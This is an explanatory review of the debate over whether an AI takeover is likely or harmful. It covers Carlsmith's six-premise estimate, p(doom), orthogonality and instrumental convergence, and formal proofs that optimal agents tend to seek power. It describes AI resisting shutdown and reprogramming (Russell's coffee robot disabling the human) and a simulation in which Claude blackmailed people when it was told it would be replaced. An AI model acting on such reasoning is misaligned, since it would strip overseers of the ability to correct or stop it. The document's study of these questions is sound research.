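# Would an AI Takeover Be Harmless? The Arguments That the Risk Is Overstated, and the Replies

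## What an AI takeover is, and why it is thought dangerous

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain effective control over the world's important decisions and resources, against the wishes of the people who held that control. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of the main arguments, found little consensus among researchers on how seriously to take this possibility. A small and vocal group expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. Others think a catastrophe is unlikely but worth studying and preventing, and sceptics such as the philosopher David Thorstad doubt that the risk is even that high.

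People who think the danger is overstated usually defend one of three claims: that a takeover is unlikely, that people would survive it, or that it would not be bad even if AI kept control permanently. These claims need different evidence, but people often confuse them in debate. For instance, a reason to think that AI would keep people alive does not support the claim that it would leave them in charge.

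### Takeover, disempowerment, extinction and existential catastrophe

Disempowerment means that people permanently lose the ability to decide their collective future, whether or not they survive. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Extinction therefore involves both, but if humanity survives, one can happen without the other.

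A takeover need not disempower people in this sense. AI systems might seize power grids, banks and armies, and people might win them back twenty years later. Disempowerment can also happen without a takeover. In a paper that *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes at length, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence because machines become more competitive in almost every social role, from labour to decision-making, without any coordinated grab for power. Firms and ministries would hand over their work willingly, and by the end nobody could take it back.

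Humanity could go extinct without an AI takeover. For example, a terrorist group might use AI to design a virus that kills everyone, while the AI itself never controls anything. An existential catastrophe can also leave billions of people alive. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be one, because it would close off most of the good futures now open to humanity.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment: domination, where AI holds illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives; and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Disenfranchisement is the closest to disempowerment as defined above. A disenfranchised person could still have a home, friends and interesting work,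 which is why some writers think life under AI rule might be tolerable. Bales concludes that AI could cause each kind, but that the most radical kinds would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting AI to gain that much power remains speculative.

### Why an AI might seek power

The standard worry is about goal-directed systems, which choose actions to bring about some outcome and change those actions when something prevents them from working. Systems can be goal-directed to different degrees. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) describes a range from an ordinary thermostat to a machine that would buy research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Much of the disagreement about AI motives is about where useful systems will fall on that range. The worry doesn't require AI to be conscious or have feelings, since "goal" here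 describes how a system selects its actions.

A misaligned system has goals that conflict with what its developers or users intended. Bales and colleagues describe two ways training can produce misaligned behaviour. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Second, developers may reward the right thing, but the system may still learn a goal that fits only the training environment. Another system, trained to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters, learned to pick up shields and kept doing so in a world with no monsters, where the shields were useless.

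A misplaced interest in shields is harmless. The argument that misalignment could be dangerous rests on the difference between a final goal, which an agent wants for itself, and an instrumental goal, which it wants because it helps achieve something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out two theses about such goals:

- **Instrumental convergence.** Agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as survival, resources and power, because these help with almost anything.
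- **Orthogonality.** Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about calculating digits of pi.

A machine whose goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible would find more digits with more computers, and none if someone switched it off. It therefore has a reason to acquire computers and to prevent anyone from switching it off, even if it doesn't hate people or value its own existence. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, which counters the reply that an AI clever enough to take over would be too wise to want to.

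The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it leaves open which ones developers are likely to produce. Bales and colleagues similarly argue that how much instrumental convergence matters for safety depends on whether power would serve the goals that future systems actually have, and that human intentions and training methods will constrain those goals.

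### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most careful attempt to turn these ideas into a full argument. The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and Carlsmith gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones hold. He did not assume superintelligence (AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking), a sudden leap in ability, or a single AI that comes to rule alone.

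1. **Possibility (65%).** It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model with reasonable accuracy what gaining power over people would achieve.
2. **Incentives (80%).** There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. The remaining 20% mostly covers the chance that collections of narrow, specialised programs would do the work as well.
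3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, in any situation they meet in use, is much harder than building systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. **Power-seeking (65%).** Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.
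5. **Disempowerment (40%).** Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. **Catastrophe (95%).** That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith thought it very hard to build a capable system with no tendency at all to seek power wrongly. He still gave the third premise just 40%, because a system only has to behave acceptably in the situations it will really face, with whatever monitoring and limits people keep in place. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before release, unless they actively deceived their testers. He allowed for "warning shots" in premise 4, meaning smaller failures that would frighten governments and companies into correcting course, and in premise 5 he allowed for the wide gap between a trillion-dollar disaster and the loss of the whole world.

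Because each probability is conditional on the ones before it, multiplying them gives the probability that all six premises are true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Multiplying the six premises' probabilities in order gives 65%, 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and finally 5.1%, which matches the "~5%" in the report. Carlsmith thought he should add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that could happen without all six premises being true, for example if someone built such systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

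He warned readers not to rely on the figure. Using low and then high values for every premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. Long chains of premises bias the total downward, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, but short chains can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. As a check, he regrouped the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This is only weak reassurance that his estimates are consistent, because he chose both sets of numbers and had grown used to the first.

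Carlsmith raised his 5% estimate to more than 10% in a note added in May 2022. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), written as he joined the AI company Anthropic, he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. This estimate has no 2070 deadline and does not use the six premises, so it is a sign of growing concern rather than a new result from the same calculation. Views about the pace of AI progress alone can change the total considerably. Someone who regards the premises about possibility and incentives as certain, and keeps the other four original numbers, gets about 10%.

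### Where the reassurances fit

The six premises make it easier to see what a given reassurance would achieve if it were sound. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne recommend a similar exercise, in which anyone who dismisses the danger explains how humanity would survive. They list four ways: science stalls, governments ban the most powerful systems, the systems have goals that spare humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. A scientific stall would make premise 1 false, and an effective ban would block the argument by keeping such systems from coming into use. In most of the common reassurances, people accept that powerful AI is coming and dispute a later step in the argument.

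| Reassurance | Premise in dispute | What follows if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| AI would have no motive to take over | 3 or 4 | A takeover is unlikely |
| AI depends on people to keep it running | 4 or 5 | A takeover is unlikely, or people survive it |
| People would notice and stop it | 4 or 5 | A takeover is unlikely |
| Trade would serve AI better than conquest | 4 | A takeover is unlikely |
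| AI would let people live | None | A takeover is survivable |
| People could live well under AI rule | 6 | A takeover is not bad |

Carlsmith's argument has no premise about deaths (fifth row). He listed extinction as one way people might lose power, but he also noted that an AI could gain most of its power peacefully, by selling valuable goods and services. Proving that everyone would survive a takeover would therefore refute the prediction of extinction, but none of his six premises.

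AI's dependence on people is hard to classify for a related reason. AI is self-sufficient if it, along with its machines and factories, could keep running and multiplying after every human died. Until then, killing everyone would also destroy the AI, which is a good reason to expect survivors. But a ruler who needs workers can pay them or force them to work. To conclude from this dependence that a takeover is unlikely, one must also assume that people would refuse to work or cut the power, and that they would do so in time.

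The idea that greater intelligence brings better values can support two conclusions. If a wise AI would refuse to seize power, premise 4 fails and a takeover is unlikely. If it would seize power and then govern well, premise 4 may be true but premise 6 is false. Carlsmith considered the second version and doubted it, seeing little reason to expect intelligent systems to converge on goals because those goals are morally right. He also conceded of premise 6, "I haven't thought about this one very much", so its 95% rests on less argument than any other number in the chain. He objected to disempowerment that people never chose, but thought that sharing power with AI systems might turn out to be right if people chose it deliberately and knew what they were doing.

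### What "p(doom)" measures

Public debate often reduces all of this to one number, "p(doom)", the probability that AI brings about doom, but people disagree about what counts as doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation among the usual meanings, and notes that there is no standard method for calculating the number. "Existential risk" is used just as broadly. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) applies it to everything from loss of control to extinction. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of personal autonomy as failures to survive, but not a world in which AI holds political control and people still run their own lives. Carlsmith would very probably call that world an existential catastrophe if people had lost control permanently and without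 choosing to.

A person's p(doom) depends on how they define doom as well as on what they expect to happen. Suppose someone gives a permanent takeover a 20% chance, and thinks half of such takeovers would kill everyone and half of the rest would ruin humanity's prospects. If we ignore other dangers, their p(doom) is 20% if doom means disempowerment, 15% if it means existential catastrophe and 10% if it means extinction. Good evidence that AI would spare people would lower the 10% but not the 20%.

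*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines doom as extinction or permanent disempowerment and gives its probability as p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that it is misaligned, and p₄ the chance that an aligned AI nevertheless resists correction. The model treats a takeover by an aligned and correctable AI as a future of abundance, not doom, so a takeover could be nearly certain while p(doom) stayed low. The paper describes both routes to doom, misalignment and resistance to correction, as routes to extinction, although its definition also includes permanent disempowerment.

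Figures quoted in the press rarely come with this much detail. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected several in 2026: 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome" from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who added that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Musk's and Hinton's figures are similar, but the two men would still disagree substantially if one meant extinction and the other loss of control, and even more if their figures covered different periods.

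## Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate, or better values?

Two common reassurances are about how intelligence relates to goals. The evolutionary argument is that people want to dominate because of how their ancestors evolved, and that AI will not want to because it has no such ancestors. The better-values argument is that a superintelligence would work out what is right and do it. If correct, either would undermine Carlsmith's fourth premise, that some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways. But they are hard to combine, because intelligence and goals are separate in the evolutionary argument, and the better-values argument requires that enough intelligence brings good goals with it.

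### The evolutionary argument

In 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, set out the evolutionary argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. It has three premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means and leaves the goal open.
2. The drives to survive and to dominate come from natural selection. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals win rank and have offspring, which is why people tend to confuse being clever with wanting to rule.
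3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct and serve whatever goals people give them.

If these premises are true, AI will not want to rule anyone unless somebody builds that wish into it. Zador and LeCun still expected AI to disrupt jobs and lead to new weapons, but they thought humans would remain in command of the weapons.

Zador and LeCun infer from other animals that the urge to dominate is more closely tied to testosterone than to intelligence. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same point when he jokes that women are an advanced intelligence that evolved without becoming ruthless conquerors,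 a line the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in an essay for Human Progress.

These examples support the first premise, since they show that intelligence can exist without a drive to conquer. They are weaker evidence that it can exist without resistance to control. As Boudry admits in a footnote to the joke, women still have an instinct for self-preservation and do not let other people rewrite their goals.

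Boudry and Pinker also accept an exception to the third premise. If AI systems had to compete to survive and copy themselves without human supervision, selection would favour the ones that resisted being switched off. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that the race between AI developers already works this way. Boudry replies that it looks more like the breeding of domestic animals, because developers choose which systems to keep and prefer friendly, obedient ones. He worries more about systems that "go feral" by escaping and copying themselves, and he thinks self-replicating AI should probably be banned.

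People who worry about takeover accept much of this argument. Bostrom warned against expecting AI to have human passions, and wrote that an artificial mind need not care at all about food, injury or reputation for their own sake. The two sides disagree over whether a system with no survival instinct could still have a reason to survive.

### The robot sent for coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that it could, using the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the Facebook comments in which several researchers argued about the article after LeCun shared it. Russell described a simple Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that move it between states and collects rewards along the way. The robot's only reward comes from delivering the coffee.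 A human might switch the robot off before it gets there, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the human intervenes. The robot then delivers the coffee with probability 0.99 if it leaves the button alone, and with probability 1 if it presses it. The robot is rewarded only for delivering the coffee, so pressing the button is the best choice, even if the chance of intervention is one in a million, provided that pressing has no downside. As Russell puts it, the robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead," so it has a reason to press the button without any fear of death or love of power.

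LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding more later. If those measures failed, people could attack the machine or build a second AI to neutralise it. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true, but manufacturers fit brakes.

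Zador doubted that killing the human would be a robot's best way to avoid being switched off. People might retaliate, or build robots to protect themselves from other robots. A robot so powerful that it had nothing to fear could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. Zador's robot would spare the human's life, but the human would no longer control it.

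LeCun then mentioned that Facebook had several years earlier stopped selecting content to maximise clicks. Russell took this as proof that competent engineers do give powerful systems the wrong objective, while LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of people noticing a bad side effect and correcting it.

LeCun's reading is fair for Facebook's software, which could not resist being changed, but it is less reassuring for a system that makes plans and understands what its developers are about to do. Bostrom argued that such a system would have an instrumental reason to protect its final goal from changes, because it is less likely to achieve a goal that it no longer pursues. The coffee robot has the same reason to avoid being reprogrammed as to avoid being switched off. LeCun's repair mechanism therefore has to work on systems that may have a reason to obstruct it.

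In the article, LeCun had argued that AI would have no motive to take over because it did not evolve. In his replies, he argued instead that AI might acquire such a motive, but that designers would prevent or correct it. This is a dispute about Carlsmith's third premise, the difficulty of alignment, and the history of primates doesn't help settle it. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher in the thread, similarly thought the disagreement was about whether people can handle misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not.

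Boudry proposes that developers give AI only conditional, time-limited goals, such as doing a task only while running and always subject to further instructions, and add a rule against resisting shutdown. He points out that no chess program resists being unplugged just before checkmate, even though unplugging it prevents it from winning. But a chess program has no information about its power supply, so its lack of resistance is weak evidence about systems that do. And writing down a limited goal does not guarantee that a system will learn it, as the shield-collecting program in the previous section showed. Boudry's proposal would answer Russell's argument if developers could be confident that training had produced the goal they wrote.

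The coffee example shows only that a system with a single aim has some reason to stay switched on, not how strong that reason would be in a system with many aims, or whether such a system would seek power over everyone. Formal work on power-seeking addresses that last question.

### Would a superintelligence revise its goals?

The better-values argument starts from the fact that people sometimes change their goals after thinking about them. A superintelligence would presumably be better than people at ethical reasoning too, so it seems odd that it would keep pursuing a pointless goal that harms everyone, such as turning the world into paperclips, Bostrom's best-known example.

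Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, developed this thought into an objection to the whole case for risk. They reconstruct that case from two premises: the orthogonality thesis, and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept both premises but argue that the conclusion does not follow, because "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about losing control concerns general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, at a much higher level. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding the means to a given goal.

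Müller and Cannon also argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout would not fix the argument. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals, so the orthogonality thesis would need new support. Purely instrumental intelligence may not be dangerous. AlphaGo, for example, is superhuman at the board game Go but has no information about anything outside the game. To threaten anyone, it would have to reason about the world outside the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could realise such things could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

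The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that a paperclip maximiser could consider preserving ecosystems instead without having a reason to do so. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is its current one, so it will choose whichever leads to more paperclips, which will usually mean continuing to make them. One exception would be if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the machine changed its goal, and promised it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The machine would then switch to preserving ecosystems because that would lead to more paperclips. Häggström concludes that the argument uses "intelligence" in the same, instrumental sense throughout.

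He also replies that a Go-playing superintelligence would be less likely than a less intelligent Go player to believe that killing all humans has negative utility. More intelligent systems are less likely to believe false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "utility" means winning at Go, and killing all humans makes no difference to the number of wins, then it is also false that killing them has negative utility.

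Häggström concedes that part of his defence is circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a supremely intelligent machine could not see past its narrow interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, making paperclips had never been its final goal. But that answer assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed goal of this kind, which Müller and Cannon question.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler criticise another part of the reasoning, the claim that being good at choosing means requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that one. This counts against the claim that a rational machine could never drop a goal, but Häggström needs only the weaker claim that a machine would usually choose to keep its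 goal because it currently wants that goal achieved. The timing argument also gives no reason to think that a machine that did drop its goal would adopt a kinder one.

### When knowing what is right would be enough

If some beliefs motivate whoever holds them, a machine might not be able to ignore what it learned about ethics. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) calls this the motivating belief objection. The argument is that some true beliefs necessarily motivate action and a more intelligent agent has more true beliefs, so a superintelligence must have certain goals. If there are moral facts to discover, those goals could include good ones.

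Häggström identifies three conditions for intelligence to bring better values. First, moral realism must be true, meaning that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Second, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn those truths. Third, learning them must be enough to make the agent act on them, which is a strong form of moral internalism. If this third condition fails, an AI may know what is right and not care. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but gives it some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk, though not to zero.

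Philosophers are divided on these questions. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, while 41% favoured internalism and 45% favoured the opposing view, externalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both realism and internalism. Dung thinks the real overlap is smaller, because realists are more likely to be externalists.

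Dung also argues that internalism would not help even if it were true. The standard objection to it is the amoralist, a person who understands ethics perfectly well but feels no pull to behave morally. Internalists usually accept that such people can exist, and deny only that an amoralist who says "I ought to help" is making a genuine moral judgement. In the same way, a superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. An internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that would not have prevented the killing. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only agents who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

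Bostrom had already argued that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if moral facts motivate anyone who fully grasps them. An agent might have other desires that outweigh this motivation, or it might be superb at prediction and planning but lack the ability to grasp moral facts fully. These replies, like the thesis itself, are only about what is possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people often move without justification from such claims to claims about what is likely.

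The philosopher Peter Railton argues only that intelligence makes better values likely. As Dung describes it, Railton thinks that learning to respond to moral features of the world and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If so, highly intelligent systems would tend to develop moral abilities too, and removing those abilities would damage the rest of their intelligence.

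Dung first replies that moral ability is different from moral motivation. This only partly answers Railton, who could say that responding properly to someone's suffering includes caring about it. Dung's second reply is stronger because it is about how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward function that its developers choose. Developers can train a system to be excellent at maximising almost any such function, including a meaningless game score, which suggests that skill and goals can vary separately. Dung leaves open whether the same is true of the very broad abilities that a superintelligence would need. If only some reward functions can produce those abilities, the range of possible goals might be narrower too.

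A superintelligence that found and followed moral truths might not be good for people. *Against Coercion* (2026) accepts that a genuine moral agent would follow objective values whatever its designers wanted. Häggström recalls an example from Bostrom in which the moral truth is that only the total amount of pleasure matters. A moral AI would then have strong reason to convert all available matter, including human beings, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they do not endorse that conclusion. So even if the better-values argument is sound, it only shows that the outcome would be good by the true moral standard, and people might not be part of that outcome.

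### What language models understand

A newer form of the better-values argument is based on language models and does not need moral realism. The idea is that these models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, already understand what people mean and value, so they won't follow instructions in absurd and destructive ways.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, apply this to language agents, programs that repeatedly call on a language model to make plans and carry them out. These agents store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. In one experiment, an agent playing Sam Moore, a resident of a simulated town, had the goal of running for local office and spent the day persuading neighbours to vote for him. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that giving a goal in plain language avoids many familiar mistakes. Researchers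 once tried to teach a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, but it learned to flip the brick over instead. A language agent told to put the red brick on the blue one would know that flipping it does not achieve the goal.

They estimate how much this should change Carlsmith's figures, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks) is built:

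| Premise | Carlsmith | Smaller reduction | Larger reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is difficult | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Some systems seek power | 65% | 49% | 32.5% |
| People lose power permanently | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | 1.9% | 0.05% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judged that language agents make the first and third premises in the table "very substantially" less likely, and illustrated that phrase with two possible reductions, by half and by a factor of ten. The reduction in the third premise depends on people being able to read an agent's plans and stop the dangerous ones, as well as on the agent's good sense.

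Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tests the idea on Russell's story of a superintelligent system that people ask to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given everyone several tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, but when he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, explaining that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering without causing unnecessary harm.

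This is good evidence against one version of the story, in which the machine takes an instruction literally because it doesn't understand what people want. GPT-4o understood that "as quickly as possible" did not mean "whatever the cost". But a system could understand this without caring about it, and would still give the right answer if it wanted people to trust it. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would hardly tell them so. A model's answers are therefore much better evidence that it knows a norm than that it would act on it, which is why researchers also test how models behave.

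Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a case where understanding was not enough to make a model behave as intended. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early language model, to give helpful answers to harmless questions, but it also explained how to steal without getting caught. Developers typically shape such models with reinforcement learning based on human approval, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that this can teach models to tell users what they want to hear. Even if an agent interprets plain-language instructions perfectly, its underlying model's training may have rewarded something slightly different from what the developers wanted.

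Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought that even if the underlying model had goals of its own, it would have little opportunity to pursue them. They argued that nobody tells the model that its answers are controlling an agent, and that any long-term plan it stored in the agent's memory would be readable. The first point is now out of date, because developers train and instruct models to work as agents. In a simulation that Boudry describes, the model Claude was told that it was a company's e-mail agent and would soon be replaced, and it responded with blackmail. Boudry regards this as role-play prompted by a contrived story, but Claude still had the information that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected it to lack.

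Thorstad's argument can withstand these objections because he makes a weaker claim, that the burden of proof is on those who predict catastrophe. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous in the relevant way, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept disempowerment to get it. Thorstad says that no known example of faulty training comes close to this, and that many involve very simple systems. This is a reasonable objection to anyone who treats catastrophe as the default. It would be reassuring only if there were also evidence that the values models express continue to guide them when they have real power and something to gain by ignoring those values.

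### Holding both reassurances

Some writers rely on both arguments. In a passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker says it is a fallacy that intelligence implies a will to power, since the two merely came together in human evolution. He also says that a system that made paperclips while ignoring every other goal would be "artificially stupid". Boudry likewise accepts that intelligence is independent of goals, but thinks that a machine willing to sacrifice everything for one cup of coffee would be stupid in the ordinary sense. Both use "intelligence" to mean bare problem-solving ability when they explain why AI would not want power, and something closer to good judgement when they explain why it would not pursue a silly goal ruthlessly. Müller and Cannon argued that the case for risk has the same ambiguity.

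Both views can be held consistently if good values come from somewhere other than intelligence. Pinker thinks they come partly from the designers, since he doubts that an advanced society would build and empower a single-minded paperclip maker. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks they come from human writing. He argues that living things have goals because they must constantly maintain themselves or die, whereas language models do not maintain themselves and get their goals from users' requests, so they have no drive to survive or dominate. But they absorb human values from the text they learn from, and he concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them.

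This explains where kindness could come from in a machine that did not evolve. Without it, the evolutionary argument would also imply that machines lack sympathy and loyalty, because natural selection gave people those too. But human writing is full of ambition, revenge and fear of death as well as kindness. Boudry acknowledges that models learn from text in which people lie and manipulate, and can reproduce that behaviour. Someone who accepts both the evolutionary argument and this explanation therefore needs a reason to think that training passes on the concern for others without the ambition. Heylighen does not claim that this happens automatically, and sees getting models to apply the ethical values they have learned as the real challenge of alignment.

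They must also answer the coffee example, since even a well-meaning machine can have a reason to stay in control. A system that wanted to cure cancer would cure less of it if someone switched it off. Heylighen answers that the real world is too complex for any machine to calculate the value of every outcome, so the kind of maximiser that would end up seeking survival and power cannot exist. But a system does not need such a calculation to notice that it cannot finish its work once it is off. A commitment to letting people stop it, even when it thinks they are making a mistake, would keep it from resisting, but neither a lack of evolved instincts nor an understanding of human values guarantees that commitment.

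## Would most goals lead an AI to seek power over everyone?

Russell's coffee robot has a reason to stay switched on, but a machine could resist shutdown without trying to rule anyone. Predicting a takeover requires a stronger form of instrumental convergence, in which AI systems with very different final goals would seek a great deal of power over people. Carlsmith's third and fourth premises rely on this idea. If power helps with almost any goal, it is hard to find a useful goal that gives an AI no reason to seek power, and some of the systems companies deploy will probably act on that reason.

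### Three claims about power

Bostrom's statement of the thesis combines a claim about goals with a claim about behaviour. Because things such as resources help with many final goals in many situations, he inferred that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents." Thorstad separates the two claims and adds a third, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs. Applied to power, they are:

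1. **Goal realisation.** Power would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals.
2. **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
3. **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity and cause an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad uses bank robbery to show why each claim needs its own argument. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, so the first claim holds for him in the case of money. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The first claim is about single goals, while the second is about whole agents, which can have many goals and may refuse to sacrifice the rest for one.

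The third claim is also about degree. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people pursue it in ways that greatly harm others, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) disagree in *Misalignment or misuse?*, where they think it plausible that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. Neither side offers much evidence, and history is a poor guide because nobody has ever had a secure chance to take such control.

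The bank example also works only if the agent has scruples. A burglar who cares only about money and is certain of escaping will rob the bank. The example shows that the argument for catastrophe needs a premise about what else an AI cares about, but not that this premise is false. Several researchers have tried to avoid relying on the premise by proving mathematically that power is worth having for most of the goals an agent could have.

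### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known of these proofs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to know whether the worry about power-seeking machines came only from treating machines like people, as critics such as LeCun and Zador suspected. Using Markov decision processes, the kind of model in which Russell described his coffee robot, they asked which actions would be best under most possible ways of assigning rewards to states, rather than under one chosen goal.

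They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In symbols, the power an agent has in state *s* is:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect if it started there and acted perfectly. The formula averages over the goals the agent might have. The discount rate, γ, is between 0 and 1, and is higher for agents that value future rewards more. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent cannot control where it already is, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

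A toy case shows how the theorem works. Suppose an agent must either shut down or stay on. Shutting down puts it permanently in one end state. Staying on lets it choose among three other end states and remain in whichever it likes best. Because the agent is very far-sighted, only the reward of its end state matters.

The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 different orders. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so it is best for a quarter of these goals, and staying on is best for the other three quarters. Any four different numbers would give the same result.

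In the theorem, "most" refers to the ways of shuffling any given set of rewards among the states. If one option leads to a larger set of end states, and that set contains a copy of everything the other option offers, at least as many shuffles will favour the larger set as the smaller one. The larger set also tends to give the agent more power. If the rewards in the toy case are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that shuts down has a power of 0.5, the average of one random number, while an agent that stays on has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three.

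Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single "game over" state, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of end states. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score. Turner and colleagues conclude that far-sighted agents would tend to avoid shutdown in many situations, because models often represent shutdown as a state with no exit.

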